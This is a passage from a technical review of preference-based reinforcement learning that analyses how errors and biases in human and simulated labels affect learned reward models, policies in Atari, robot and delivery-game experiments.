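The choice of learning algorithm also made a large difference. With oracle labels and no demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agent had scored about 0. In BeamRider, it scored 3,000, compared with 10,000 for the 2017 agent.

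### How often the contractors were wrong

Two of the four possible causes of a gap concern the labellers, who may mislabel or may want something other than the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of the contractors' labels were mistakes. They also found that corrupting oracle labels at the same rates had a minor effect in most games but a severe one in Montezuma's Revenge.

In Breakout and Pong, an oracle that made errors at the contractors' rate did nearly as well as a perfect one, while the contractors did clearly worse, so mistakes can't explain much of the shortfall. The preference for hitting the ball is the more likely cause. In Montezuma's Revenge, the mistakes and the dislike of deaths both hurt performance. Few clips in that game contain any points, so most of the oracle's labels are ties and only a few carry information about what earns a reward. The game is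 probably so sensitive to mistakes because some of them fall among those few labels.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers distinguished mistakes from deliberate choices, which can be hard to do. If a contractor prefers a clip with no points to a clip with points and a death, the label is wrong by the game's score but may be what the contractor meant.

### Simulated imperfect labellers

The imperfect oracles that Lee and colleagues wrote for simulated-robot tasks make it possible to study one fault at a time:

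| Labeller | Rule |
|---|---|
| Mistake | flips 10% of the oracle's answers |
| Stoc | chooses at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities calculated from the true returns |
| Myopic | counts the reward at each step 10% less than at the step after it |
| Equal | declares a tie when the two returns are close |
| Skip | gives no answer when both returns are low |

Mistake is as likely to be wrong about an obvious pair as about a difficult one, while Stoc is wrong mostly when the two returns are close. Stoc prefers a return of 31 to a return of 30 only 73% of the time, but it prefers 35 to 30 more than 99% of the time.

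Myopic imitates a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step carries less than 1% as much as the last.

For Equal and Skip, the threshold for "close" or "low" is a tenth of the current policy's average return over a stretch as long as the clip. If that average is 30, the threshold is 3, so Equal treats returns of 31 and 29 as a tie. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so behaviour that once got an answer no longer gets one.

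Lee and colleagues tested these labellers on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, using PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method, with ten runs for each combination. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labeller made no errors, even if it declared ties (Equal) or skipped queries (Skip), but they often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, Equal and Skip worked better than the oracle. The oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, so the reward model learns from a difference that hardly matters. This is a reason to let human labellers answer "tie" or "can't tell".

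Lee and colleagues also tried to make training less sensitive to wrong labels by softening the labels, so that a preference of (1, 0) became (0.95, 0.05), but this helped very little. The correction that Ibarz and colleagues describe softens the model's prediction instead of the label, although Lee and colleagues attribute their technique to the earlier Atari papers. In the earlier example with learned returns of 12 and 2, softening the prediction cut the loss on a wrong answer from 10.0 to 3.0, while softening the label cuts it only to 9.5. The poor result for softened labels is therefore weak evidence about the correction used in the Atari games.

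### Finding and flipping wrong labels

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, propose a method that looks for wrong labels during training. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns in their data before they memorise exceptions. A wrong label is usually an exception, so for a while it has a high loss. Each time the reward model retrains, RIME checks the loss on every label:

- If the loss is below a lower threshold, RIME trusts the label and trains on it.
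- If the loss is above 6.9, RIME flips the label and trains on the opposite answer. At this loss, the model gives the recorded answer a probability of only 1 in 1,000.
- If the loss is in between, RIME leaves the label out for now.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose that no correct label has a loss greater than ρ. Then the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), and every wrong answer a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ). The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

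−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.5, correct labels have losses of up to 0.5 and wrong labels have losses of 0.93 or more, so any threshold between these values separates them perfectly. Above a ρ of 0.69, the two ranges overlap and no threshold separates them perfectly. Nobody knows in practice which labels are correct, so RIME sets ρ to the highest loss among the labels it last trained on. It also adds a margin, which shrinks during training, to protect correct labels about new behaviour. These labels can have a high loss because the model hasn't seen similar behaviour before.

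A filter like this needs a reasonably good reward model from the start, or it will throw out the wrong labels. RIME therefore trains the reward model to predict how unfamiliar each state is before any labels arrive.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on several robot tasks with randomly flipped labels. These are the average returns on the simulated walking task, with 500 labels and five runs per figure:

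| Labels flipped | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 749 | 909 |
| 20% | 490 | 806 |
| 30% | 230 | 493 |

With twice as many labels and 30% of them flipped, RIME's return rose to 741 and PEBBLE's to 431. RIME did much worse at higher error rates. With 1,000 labels, its return was 498 when 40% were wrong and 164 when 45% were wrong. With 10,000 labels and 45% of them wrong, its return was only 313.

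Labelling errors did more harm in other tasks. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE's return fell from 620 with oracle labels to 292 when 10% of the labels were wrong. The same error rate was harmless in most of the Atari games, so we can't predict how good a policy will be from the labeller's error rate alone. The Atari agents had more labels than the robot and also had demonstrations to learn from, and either difference could explain why the errors did them less harm.

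Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with human labels. They asked five students who knew nothing about robotics to teach the one-legged Hopper robot to do backflips, and told them only the goal. Each student gave 100 labels to RIME and 100 to PEBBLE, in shuffled order, without knowing which algorithm would receive each answer. Each policy learned from one student's labels. RIME did much better than PEBBLE and learned to perform several backflips in a row.

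Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with the reward function used as the standard. With random errors at that rate, RIME did poorly on the walking task even with ten times as many labels, so the students' disagreements were probably not all random errors. A backflip has no natural score, and the standard was a formula that experts had written by hand. A student who consistently cares about a clean landing, for example, may often contradict the formula and still teach a good backflip. Because such preferences are consistent, RIME can learn from them, but it also can't correct them when they are harmful. If a labeller always prefers hitting the ball to scoring, those labels are consistent with each other and pass the filter.

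### Errors on particular kinds of clips

Randomly flipped labels are not very realistic, because people are more likely to be wrong about some pairs than others. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested errors that depend on what the clips contain. They flipped labels on pairs that looked alike, differed greatly in the forces at the robot's joints, or received almost equal scores from the reward model, and on mixtures of these. They trained three simulated robots with RIME, using five runs for each condition.

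The mixtures, each of which combined a feature of the clips with nearly equal scores from the reward model, usually did the most damage. Errors on pairs with nearly equal scores could also do great harm on their own. With 30% of labels flipped, a running robot's average return was 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on these pairs. A likely reason is that RIME accepts both right and wrong answers on such pairs. When the model gives both clips the same score, either answer has a loss of 0.69, which is below the 0.97 where RIME's lower threshold settled on the walking task with 30% errors, according to Cheng and colleagues.

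Li and colleagues compared eight kinds of error with random errors on three robots, making 24 comparisons at each error rate. When 10% of labels were wrong, the return was lower than with random errors in 20 of the 24. At 20% it was lower in only 11, about the number expected if the kind of error made no difference. It was lower in 18 at 30% and in 16 at 40%.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. All eight kinds of error are compared with the same random-error result for each robot, so if that result is high by luck, all eight will look worse by comparison. For the four-legged robot at the 10% rate, the random-error result was 575 with a standard deviation of 270, and all eight kinds fell below it. Li and colleagues conclude that errors tied to the clips' features are harder for RIME to detect, but they infer this from the lower returns and don't report how many flipped labels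 RIME caught. Some errors may have lowered returns more without being harder to detect.

Some of the simulated errors are also harsher than human ones. When Li and colleagues target the pairs that the model scores almost equally, they flip all of those pairs' labels. A person who can't tell two clips apart has to guess, and will be right half the time.

Even with random errors, RIME did worse on the walking task in Li and colleagues' tests than Cheng and colleagues had reported. With 1,000 labels, 30% of them flipped, its average return was 363, compared with the reported 741. Across the different kinds of error, algorithms with no filter often did better than RIME. A filter that works well in one laboratory's simulations may therefore not work as well with real labellers, and neither paper tests it on a large group of people.

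Errors that follow a pattern can also be less harmful than random ones. On the walking task with 30% errors, RIME's return was 625 when the errors fell on pairs with very different joint forces, well above its result with random errors. Li and colleagues suggest that such a pattern is easy to recognise. When a small vision-language model labelled pictures of a cart balancing a pole, it was wrong on 46% of queries, but the agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of pictures in which the pole stood at nearly the same angle, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the learned reward.

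## Crowd workers in a delivery grid: do people compare reward totals?

Most of the experiments so far count a label as wrong when the chosen segment has the lower total reward. This standard makes sense only if people choose between segments by adding up rewards. In 2022, Knox and colleagues used crowd workers and a small delivery game to test that assumption against their own proposal, that people respond to regret.

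### Two models of a label

The usual model is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each segment's total reward, or partial return, as its score. It can also be written as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(return(B) − return(A)))

The other model uses regret, which is what a segment's decisions cost compared with perfect play. If every action has a certain outcome,

regret(A) = V(start) − (return(A) + V(end))

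Here V(start) is the return that a perfect player would earn from the segment's first state, and V(end) is the return that a perfect player would earn from its last state. A segment without mistakes has a regret of 0. People tend to choose the segment with the lower regret:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

Suppose each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. Two three-step segments start five steps from the goal. One moves towards the goal and ends two steps away, while the other moves away from it and ends eight steps away.

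| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| V(start) | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| V(end) | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Regret | 5 − (−3 + 8) = 0 | 5 − (−3 + 2) = 6 |

The partial returns are equal, so the first model predicts that people will split evenly. The second predicts that 99.8% will choose the segment that goes towards the goal.

The models can also make opposite predictions. Suppose there is a coin worth 1 on the first square in the wrong direction. Fetching it takes two extra steps, so a perfect player would ignore it and V(start) is still 5. The segment that goes the wrong way now has a return of −2 and a regret of 5. The partial return model predicts that 27% of people will choose the segment that goes towards the goal, while the regret model predicts 99.3%.

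An oracle that adds up rewards would count that choice as a mistake, even though the person understood the task perfectly. A reward model that assumes people compare partial return would have to fit the choice some other way, perhaps by assigning no value to coins or some reward to squares near the goal. More labels wouldn't correct this, because sensible people would keep giving the same answer. Some of the labels that the Atari researchers counted as errors may have been choices like this.

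### The game, the lesson and the tests

In the delivery game, a van moves one square at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The episode ends when the van reaches its destination, which adds 50, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour.

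The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and received $5. They had to be in the United States and have at least 100 completed jobs and an approval rating of 99% or more. They first drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then played two episodes on the map used in the study. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three steps long, with the same four possible answers as in the Atari experiments. The researchers again discarded "can't tell" answers.

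Afterwards, the workers answered questions about the game, such as whether running into a roadblock is ever a good choice (it is, if the way around costs more). The researchers dropped anyone who scored below 4.5 out of 7, a threshold they chose after looking at the distribution of scores. They also dropped anyone who had ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one.

Of 143 workers, 58 failed the questions and another 35 failed the sheep check. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences, so the results describe the roughly one-third of workers who learned the game and paid attention. A project without a known reward could use similar checks, but only for outcomes that everyone agrees are terrible.

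### Which model predicts the workers' answers

Knox and colleagues gave each model the game's true rewards and measured how well it predicted held-out labels. The table shows the average cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, and the typical probability (geometric mean) that this loss implies for the recorded answer.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
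| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 0.58 |

Regret did better than partial return, but neither predicted individual answers well. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the difference might be smaller on an ordinary set of clips.

The last model in the table adds up V(start), the partial return and V(end), each with its own weight. Regret corresponds to weights of −1, 1 and 1, and partial return to weights of 0, 1 and 0. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, which is closer to regret than to partial return. The workers gave almost as much weight to how good the van's final position was as to what it earned on the way, but only about half as much to how good its starting position was.

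The researchers also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed for their contractors. This didn't improve any model's predictions, possibly because the filtering had already removed the workers most likely to answer carelessly.

### How many labels a good policy needed

In the next test, Knox and colleagues hid the true rewards and learned reward functions from the workers' labels. They randomly split the 1,812 preferences into equal parts, learned a reward function from each part under each model, and calculated the best policy for each function. They then counted the near-optimal policies, which they defined as those with a normalized return above 0.9.

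When the labels were split into 1 to 10 parts, each with at least 181 labels, both models led to a near-optimal policy on every part. The regret model still had the higher average return in all but three of these parts. With 20 to 100 parts, each with about 18 to 91 labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. The difference in returns was statistically significant for 20 and 50 parts but not for 100 (p = 0.076).

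For this game, fewer than 200 labels from lay people could replace the true reward function. But the task was much easier than an Atari game. The reward function had only six numbers to learn, and the researchers computed the best policy directly instead of using a reinforcement learning algorithm, which might have failed. The workers also knew the rewards in advance.

The partial return model succeeded only because the researchers had collected extra labels to help it. They first gathered 1,437 preferences, mostly on pairs of segments with the same number of steps. From these labels, the regret model produced a policy that scored 0.999, while the partial return model's policy scored −12.7, far worse than random driving.

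This happens because such labels can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. Suppose the learner adds 2, so that an ordinary step has a reward of 1 instead of −1. Every three-step segment gains 6, so the difference between any two segments stays the same and the partial return model predicts the same answers. But the best policy is now to drive around forever without making the delivery.

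To fix this, the researchers added pairs in which one segment ends early, and set the reward after the end of an episode to 0. Adding 2 to the reward for each step then raises the total by 2 for a segment that ends after one step and by 6 for a three-step segment, so the labels can reveal the mistake. When the researchers removed only these pairs from the full data, the score fell to −12.7 again. The regret model doesn't need these pairs, because changing the reward for each step also changes the best way to act.

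The labels that led to the score of −12.7 gave a nearly perfect policy under the other formula, so the crowd workers alone don't explain the low score. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem in their robot tasks by making every episode the same length. Knox and colleagues suspect that the problem is part of why so many researchers use episodes of equal length.

### Tests without people

Knox and colleagues also compared the models on 100 randomly generated delivery maps, using a program instead of workers to label the pairs. The program followed one model, and the learner assumed that same model. In one set of these tests, with 100 labels per map, the regret model gave near-optimal policies on 90 maps and the partial return model on 80. With 3,000 labels, these counts were 96 and 91. These tests measure how well each model would work if people followed it exactly, but not whether people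 do follow it.

The ranking changed when the learner assumed the wrong model. Learning from regret-based labels as if they reflected partial return worked better than the reverse, so the regret learner may be more sensitive to labels that don't fit its assumption. Knox and colleagues don't find this worrying, because their workers' answers didn't follow partial return.

There is also a theoretical argument for regret. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a bet with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The bet is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, the bet would be worth −0.5 and the safe option would be better. A person who always prefers the higher total ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so even unlimited labels from that person would not reveal whether the agent should bet.

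Regret instead compares the chosen action with the action that has the best average outcome, so taking the bet with a prize of 11 has a regret of 0 even if it loses. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels always identify the best policies. Labels based on partial return can also do so in the betting example if people make errors at exactly the rates that Bradley-Terry predicts, since the frequency of errors then shows how far apart the rewards are. The researchers consider it undesirable to depend on errors following that exact pattern.

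### The cost of knowing perfect play

One objection to the regret model is that it requires knowing how a perfect player would act. For the learning algorithm, the difficulty is computational. V depends on the reward function, which changes with every training update, so in principle the algorithm would have to solve the whole task again each time.

Knox and colleagues reply that an approximation is enough. They generated random reward functions, found the best policy for each, and kept 70 different policies. For each policy, they calculated the expected number of steps, coins, roadblocks and so on from every square. To estimate V for a new set of rewards, the algorithm multiplies these counts by the rewards and picks the policy with the highest total, which takes very little time. The researchers removed any policy that was optimal for the true rewards so that the algorithm wouldn't have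 the answer in advance.

They admit that learning was slower and less stable this way, and that finding a useful set of policies could be difficult in a complex task. They compare the situation to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. Its first algorithms also had to solve the task repeatedly, and later ones made great progress. The comparison is encouraging but doesn't show that the method would work in an Atari game. A later method, contrastive preference learning, avoids recalculating V for each new reward function by using the regret model to train a policy directly from preferences, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

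The objection also applies to the labeller, and it matters more when the labeller is not an expert. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people with less expertise will be worse at telling the best behaviour from slightly inferior behaviour. Their workers often couldn't have known the best route, yet regret still predicted their answers better than partial return did. That is reassuring for a game that takes a few minutes to learn, but less so for a task in which a good move looks pointless to a beginner.

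### Teaching people to fit the formula

Researchers could also leave the formula alone and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery game, aiming at partial return with some participants and at regret with others. They tried three kinds of intervention:

- **Showing the quantity.** Each segment appeared with its partial return or its regret next to it. Nobody told the participants to use the number.
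- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the quantity, saw an example of how to choose by it, and practised on pairs with feedback. One version tested them on the same kind of map and another on a new space-themed game with different rewards.
- **Rewording the question.** "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

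The table shows how often people's answers matched a strict version of each model, which always favours the better segment. Each cell gives the figure for the control group first, then the figure for the intervention group.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
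| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing participants the quantity worked well for both models, but it requires the true reward function, so it can't help on a task where nobody has one. Training participants worked for both models on the same game, but only for partial return on the new one. In the study with the new game, participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning two games and a difficult calculation tired them out. Rewording the question had a clear effect only for partial return.

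The control groups also help with a doubt about the 2022 study. In the experiment that showed the quantity, all participants saw regret on the screen during practice, under the name "opportunity cost", and the researchers say they taught the game the same way as Knox and colleagues. If so, the 2022 workers had been introduced to regret before they labelled anything, which may have influenced their answers. In the later training experiment, the control group saw only the running score, which is the partial return. Their answers still matched regret more often than partial return, 68.8% compared with 53.7%. Ties may account for some of that difference, because short segments often have equal totals, and the strict partial return model then predicts no preference.

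People also seemed to find regret a more natural rule than partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the trained participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, so people taught partial return often disagreed with the answers they had learned to give.

The groups were small, and the statistical tests treat every label as independent although each person gave about 50 of them. Changes of more than 20 percentage points are still convincing, but smaller ones could come from one or two unusual people. In the training experiment on a single game, the researchers also dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. The training may have caused this difference by helping people understand the game, but the researchers still compared nearly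 everyone in one group with the best half of the other.

Better-fitting labels didn't always produce better policies. Showing people either partial return or regret generally led to near-optimal policies more often, and so did training them on regret. Training people on partial return for the same game made the learned policies worse than the control group's, even though the labels fitted the partial return model far better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what can be learned from partial return labels. In the new game, training on regret seemed to improve the policies without measurably changing how well the labels fitted the regret model, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance.

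The last experiment added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so a good decision can have a bad result. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people judge where the van ended up, including the effect of luck. The question had no significant effect of that kind, but it made people's answers fit regret, which ignores luck, significantly better. Changing the question can therefore change people's answers in a direction the researcher didn't predict.

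In the Atari experiments, both Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened inside the clip, which is close to asking about immediate outcomes. In the delivery game, asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by about ten percentage points, but roughly a third of the answers still contradicted it. The Atari contractors may have followed their instruction just as incompletely, for example when they rewarded an Enduro driver for gaining on a car it hadn't yet passed.

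### What labellers believe about the agent

The regret formula also assumes that labellers expect perfect play after the segment, since V(end) is what a perfect player would earn from that point. A labeller may not expect this of the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes that people judge a segment by what they believe this particular agent can do. This replaces the perfect player's V in the formula with the V of an agent that has the abilities the labeller imagines.

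Suppose again that each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 10. Two segments have the same start and the same partial return. One ends three steps from the goal, on a narrow path beside a pit, and the other ends five steps away on a safe road. A perfect agent would get 7 from the first position and 5 from the second, so a labeller who expects perfect play chooses the narrow path with probability 0.88. Another labeller thinks the agent will fall into the pit one time in ten and get a total of −50 when it does. The narrow path is then worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 50 = 1.3, and the probability of choosing it drops to 0.02.

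These two people want the same thing and both reason correctly, but their labels conflict. If the agent turns out to be clumsy, training on the first person's labels will send it along the edge of the pit. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives an example of this kind of mismatch, in which labellers overestimate the agent's abilities and the trained policy performs worse as a result.

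The paper also reports an experiment in which researchers primed people to hold different beliefs about the agent's abilities, which produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. Instructions can therefore influence labels through what they imply about the agent, even when the description of the goal stays the same. Statistical significance alone doesn't show that the effect is large enough to spoil a policy, but telling labellers how capable the agent is likely to be after training might make their answers more useful.

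Labellers may also adjust their answers because they know a machine will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024 and 2025) in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have. Such a label may be good teaching, but a model based on partial return or regret would treat it as the person's honest comparison of two segments.

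## A crowd of fifty per query against an oracle on a simulated walker

The delivery-game workers judged segments that the researchers had chosen in advance. In a full training loop, the clips change as the agent improves, and people who can tell standing from flailing may not be able to tell a good gait from a slightly better one. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple studied non-experts' labels over whole training runs. They collected fifty opinions on every query and did ten runs per task, compared with one run for each human result in the Atari experiments.

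### How the crowd labelled

The agent controlled the walker, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The walker comes from the *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of benchmark tasks. The reward for standing depends on keeping the torso upright and above a minimum height, and the rewards for walking and running also depend on forward speed. Each step earns between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000.

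For each task, Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the true reward, on oracle labels and on crowd labels. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They collected labels in ten rounds, every 20,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 190,000. In each round, the system picked 200 pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, and fifty people compared each pair. The most common answer became the label. Each policy trained on 100 labels per round, or 1,000 in all.

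The researchers collected twice as many labels as they needed because they expected to lose some. They dropped every pair for which the most common answer was "cannot tell", which removed at most 27 pairs in any round, and drew ten random sets of 100 from the rest. Any two of these sets share about half their labels or slightly more, so the ten runs show how much the results depend on the random seed and the choice of pairs, but not how much they would change with a different crowd.

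The 2,033 participants came from an internal crowdsourcing platform that paid them per comparison and let them stop whenever they liked. They gave about 280,000 answers in total, an average of 138 each, with individual counts ranging from 1 to 1,897. The platform kept everyone anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether any participants knew about robotics.

For walking, participants received the instructions that Christiano and colleagues had written for a similar robot. Those instructions put movement to the right first and height second. Metcalf and colleagues wrote similar instructions for standing and running.

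### The first round

Before the first round, every policy had spent 1,000 steps acting at random and 9,000 exploring, with no information about the task. The crowd and the oracle could therefore judge exactly the same clips, and the same 200 pairs served for all three tasks. The researchers removed the 27 pairs that the crowd couldn't judge from the oracle's labels too. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, trained policies for another 20,000 steps, and measured the normalized return:

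| Task | Label match | Crowd labels | Oracle labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Walk | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Run | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The crowd's labels gave better policies on all three tasks. However, these figures compare policies that had had very little training, including the one trained on the true reward. SAC is slow to learn running even from the true reward, so both running policies were probably still poor, despite the normalized return of 1.01. The paper also gives no spread for these averages, so a difference of 0.05 could be chance.

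Policies trained on more similar labels didn't show smaller differences in the last column. The gap was largest for walking, where the labels matched most often, and smallest for running, where they matched least.

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that an easy task is easy for both the agent and the labellers, so it produces both a higher label match and a bigger benefit from human labels. They say that ranking the tasks by benefit gives the same order as ranking them by how easily SAC learns them. But they also report that SAC learns to stand faster than it learns to walk, while the benefit was larger for walking. Even if the two rankings did agree, with only three tasks that would happen by chance one time in six.

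Ties are a simpler reason why label match is a poor guide. The oracle declared no ties in the first round, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. Suppose the crowd calls 20% of pairs a tie and picks the same clip as the oracle on 89% of the others. Label match would then be 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.71, which matches the figure for standing, even though the crowd chose the clip with the lower return in only 9% of all pairs.

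### How ties may help

Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain the crowd's early advantage. At the start of training, most clips show a robot flailing on the ground. Two such clips almost never have the same return, so the oracle picks a winner, however small the difference. People were more willing to say that neither was better.

The training rule shows why this could matter. When the reward model learns from a query, it changes the gap between the two learned returns, R(A) − R(B), in proportion to

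w(A) − P(A over B)

where w(A) is the stored weight for clip A, and P is the probability that the model currently gives to A. Suppose the model starts with equal scores, so P is 0.5. If the oracle picks A, w(A) is 1 and the push towards A is 0.5, whether A's true return is higher by 0.01 or by 10. If the crowd declares a tie, w(A) is 0.5 and there is no push. If the model already favours A with a probability of 0.7, the oracle's label pushes it further by 0.3, while the tie pulls it back by 0.2.

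To match the oracle's label, the reward model therefore has to use some difference between the two flailing robots, perhaps a bent knee, and it may then reward that detail in other clips as well. With only 100 labels, it has little other evidence to correct this. If the label were a tie, the model would learn that the knee made no difference.

Lee and colleagues' experiments support this, since their scripted labeller that declared ties did better than the oracle on a four-legged robot. But Metcalf and colleagues didn't test it directly, for example by removing the crowd's ties or letting the oracle declare some. People may also have favoured clips of the robot getting up, as the Enduro contractors favoured a car gaining on the one ahead. That would help the agent early in training even if nobody declared a tie.

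### After the last round

The crowd's advantage was brief. Over the whole labelling period, the two kinds of label gave almost the same results, and after the last round the policies trained on crowd labels fell behind. The table gives average normalized returns for both periods:

| Task | Crowd, up to step 190,000 | Oracle, up to step 190,000 | Crowd, after | Oracle, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
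| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The policies trained on crowd labels improved at walking and running, but less than those trained on oracle labels. At standing, they hardly improved, while the policies trained on oracle labels came close to the true-reward result. The paper describes this as a drop in performance, but the policies trained on crowd labels didn't get worse relative to those trained on the true reward.

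The oracle results also show how much of the final shortfall came from the crowd's labels. At running, policies trained on oracle labels fell 0.40 short of the true-reward result, and the crowd's labels added only 0.07 to that gap. At walking, the oracle gap was 0.09 and the crowd's labels added 0.11. At standing, the oracle gap was 0.04 and the crowd's labels added 0.35, so almost all of the loss came from replacing the oracle with people. This is surprising because standing is the easiest of the three tasks for the agent.

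The paper reports spreads of 0.03 to 0.05 for the later results but no significance tests. The gaps for standing and walking are much larger than these spreads, while the gap for running is only slightly larger.

Nobody added labels after step 190,000, so the last 310,000 steps tested how well a finished reward model held up while a policy kept optimising against it. The oracle-trained reward models went through the same test, so the lack of new labels can't explain the gap by itself. But it could have widened the gap, because nobody was marking down behaviour that exploited the reward model's errors, as labellers had done in the Atari games. A few more rounds of labelling would have shown whether people could correct that behaviour.

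### Did people lose the ability to judge?

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people can no longer guide the policy as well as the oracle once all the clips look similar to the target behaviour. The oracle can still detect that one torso is a centimetre higher than the other, but a person may not notice. The reward model would then not capture the small differences that a policy needs to learn from late in training.

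People agreed more as the robot improved, although this explanation alone would imply more disagreement. Fleiss' kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. For standing, ties became steadily rarer and people increasingly favoured the same clip, yet the policies trained on crowd labels fell furthest behind on that task. The paper is inconsistent about whether labelling became harder for people as the policy improved. Its list of main findings says it did, but its discussion of agreement says it may have become easier.

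The explanation fits walking and running better. In both tasks, ties became more frequent at some point during training, and in the last round they were about as common as preferences. People may well have had trouble ranking those clips, although the final gaps were much smaller than for standing.

A rival explanation is that people judged the walker by different criteria from the benchmark's, in which case they would agree with each other but not with the oracle. Standing fits this explanation. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most pairs for standing, which was not true of walking or running. But across all of training, the crowd's labels matched the oracle's least often for standing.

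The difference may have been in posture, though the paper doesn't establish this. In the *DeepMind Control Suite*, rewards of this kind can decrease smoothly as a quantity moves outside its target range. A slightly crouching robot might look to most people like it is standing, but lose some reward at every step because its torso is too low. A policy that learned such a crouch could have a normalized return of about 0.6. Checking this guess would require measuring the trained robots' torso heights.

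### The walker that ran

In pictures of a policy trained on the crowd's labels for walking, both feet leave the ground, so the robot is running. This looks like the clearest sign of a difference in goals, but Metcalf and colleagues note that the walking and running behaviours may have been swapped. They couldn't tell whether both feet left the ground in the policy trained to run.

However, a robot that runs upright in the walking task can score as well as one that walks. The benchmark rewards an upright torso, height and forward speed, and has no term for gait. In this task, its speed term reaches its maximum at 1 metre per second and stays there at higher speeds. Training on the true reward therefore wouldn't encourage a policy to keep a foot on the ground. The crowd's instructions didn't mention gait either.

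The speed limit in the oracle's reward may have mattered more than the gait. The crowd's instructions put movement to the right first and set no limit on useful speed. If one clip shows an upright robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and another shows a badly leaning robot moving at 3 metres per second, a person who follows the instructions picks the faster robot. The oracle gives both the full reward for speed, so it picks the upright one.

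This conflict can arise only when the robot moves fast enough in both clips, which is more likely late in training. Label match for walking did fall in the last two rounds, roughly when the policies began to diverge. In the running task, the speed reward keeps rising up to 8 metres per second, so such conflicts should be rare, and label match rose slightly at the end. This pattern fits the explanation, but Metcalf and colleagues didn't test it, and it can't account for the standing task, which has no speed term.

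People's expectations of the robot may also have changed during the walker study. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports that such expectations can affect labels. Clips from the first round showed a helpless robot, while clips from the last showed a fairly capable one. If people judged the later clips by a higher standard, the reward model had to fit both standards, because the earlier labels stayed in its training data. Nobody labelled the same pair early and late, so the study can't show whether this happened.

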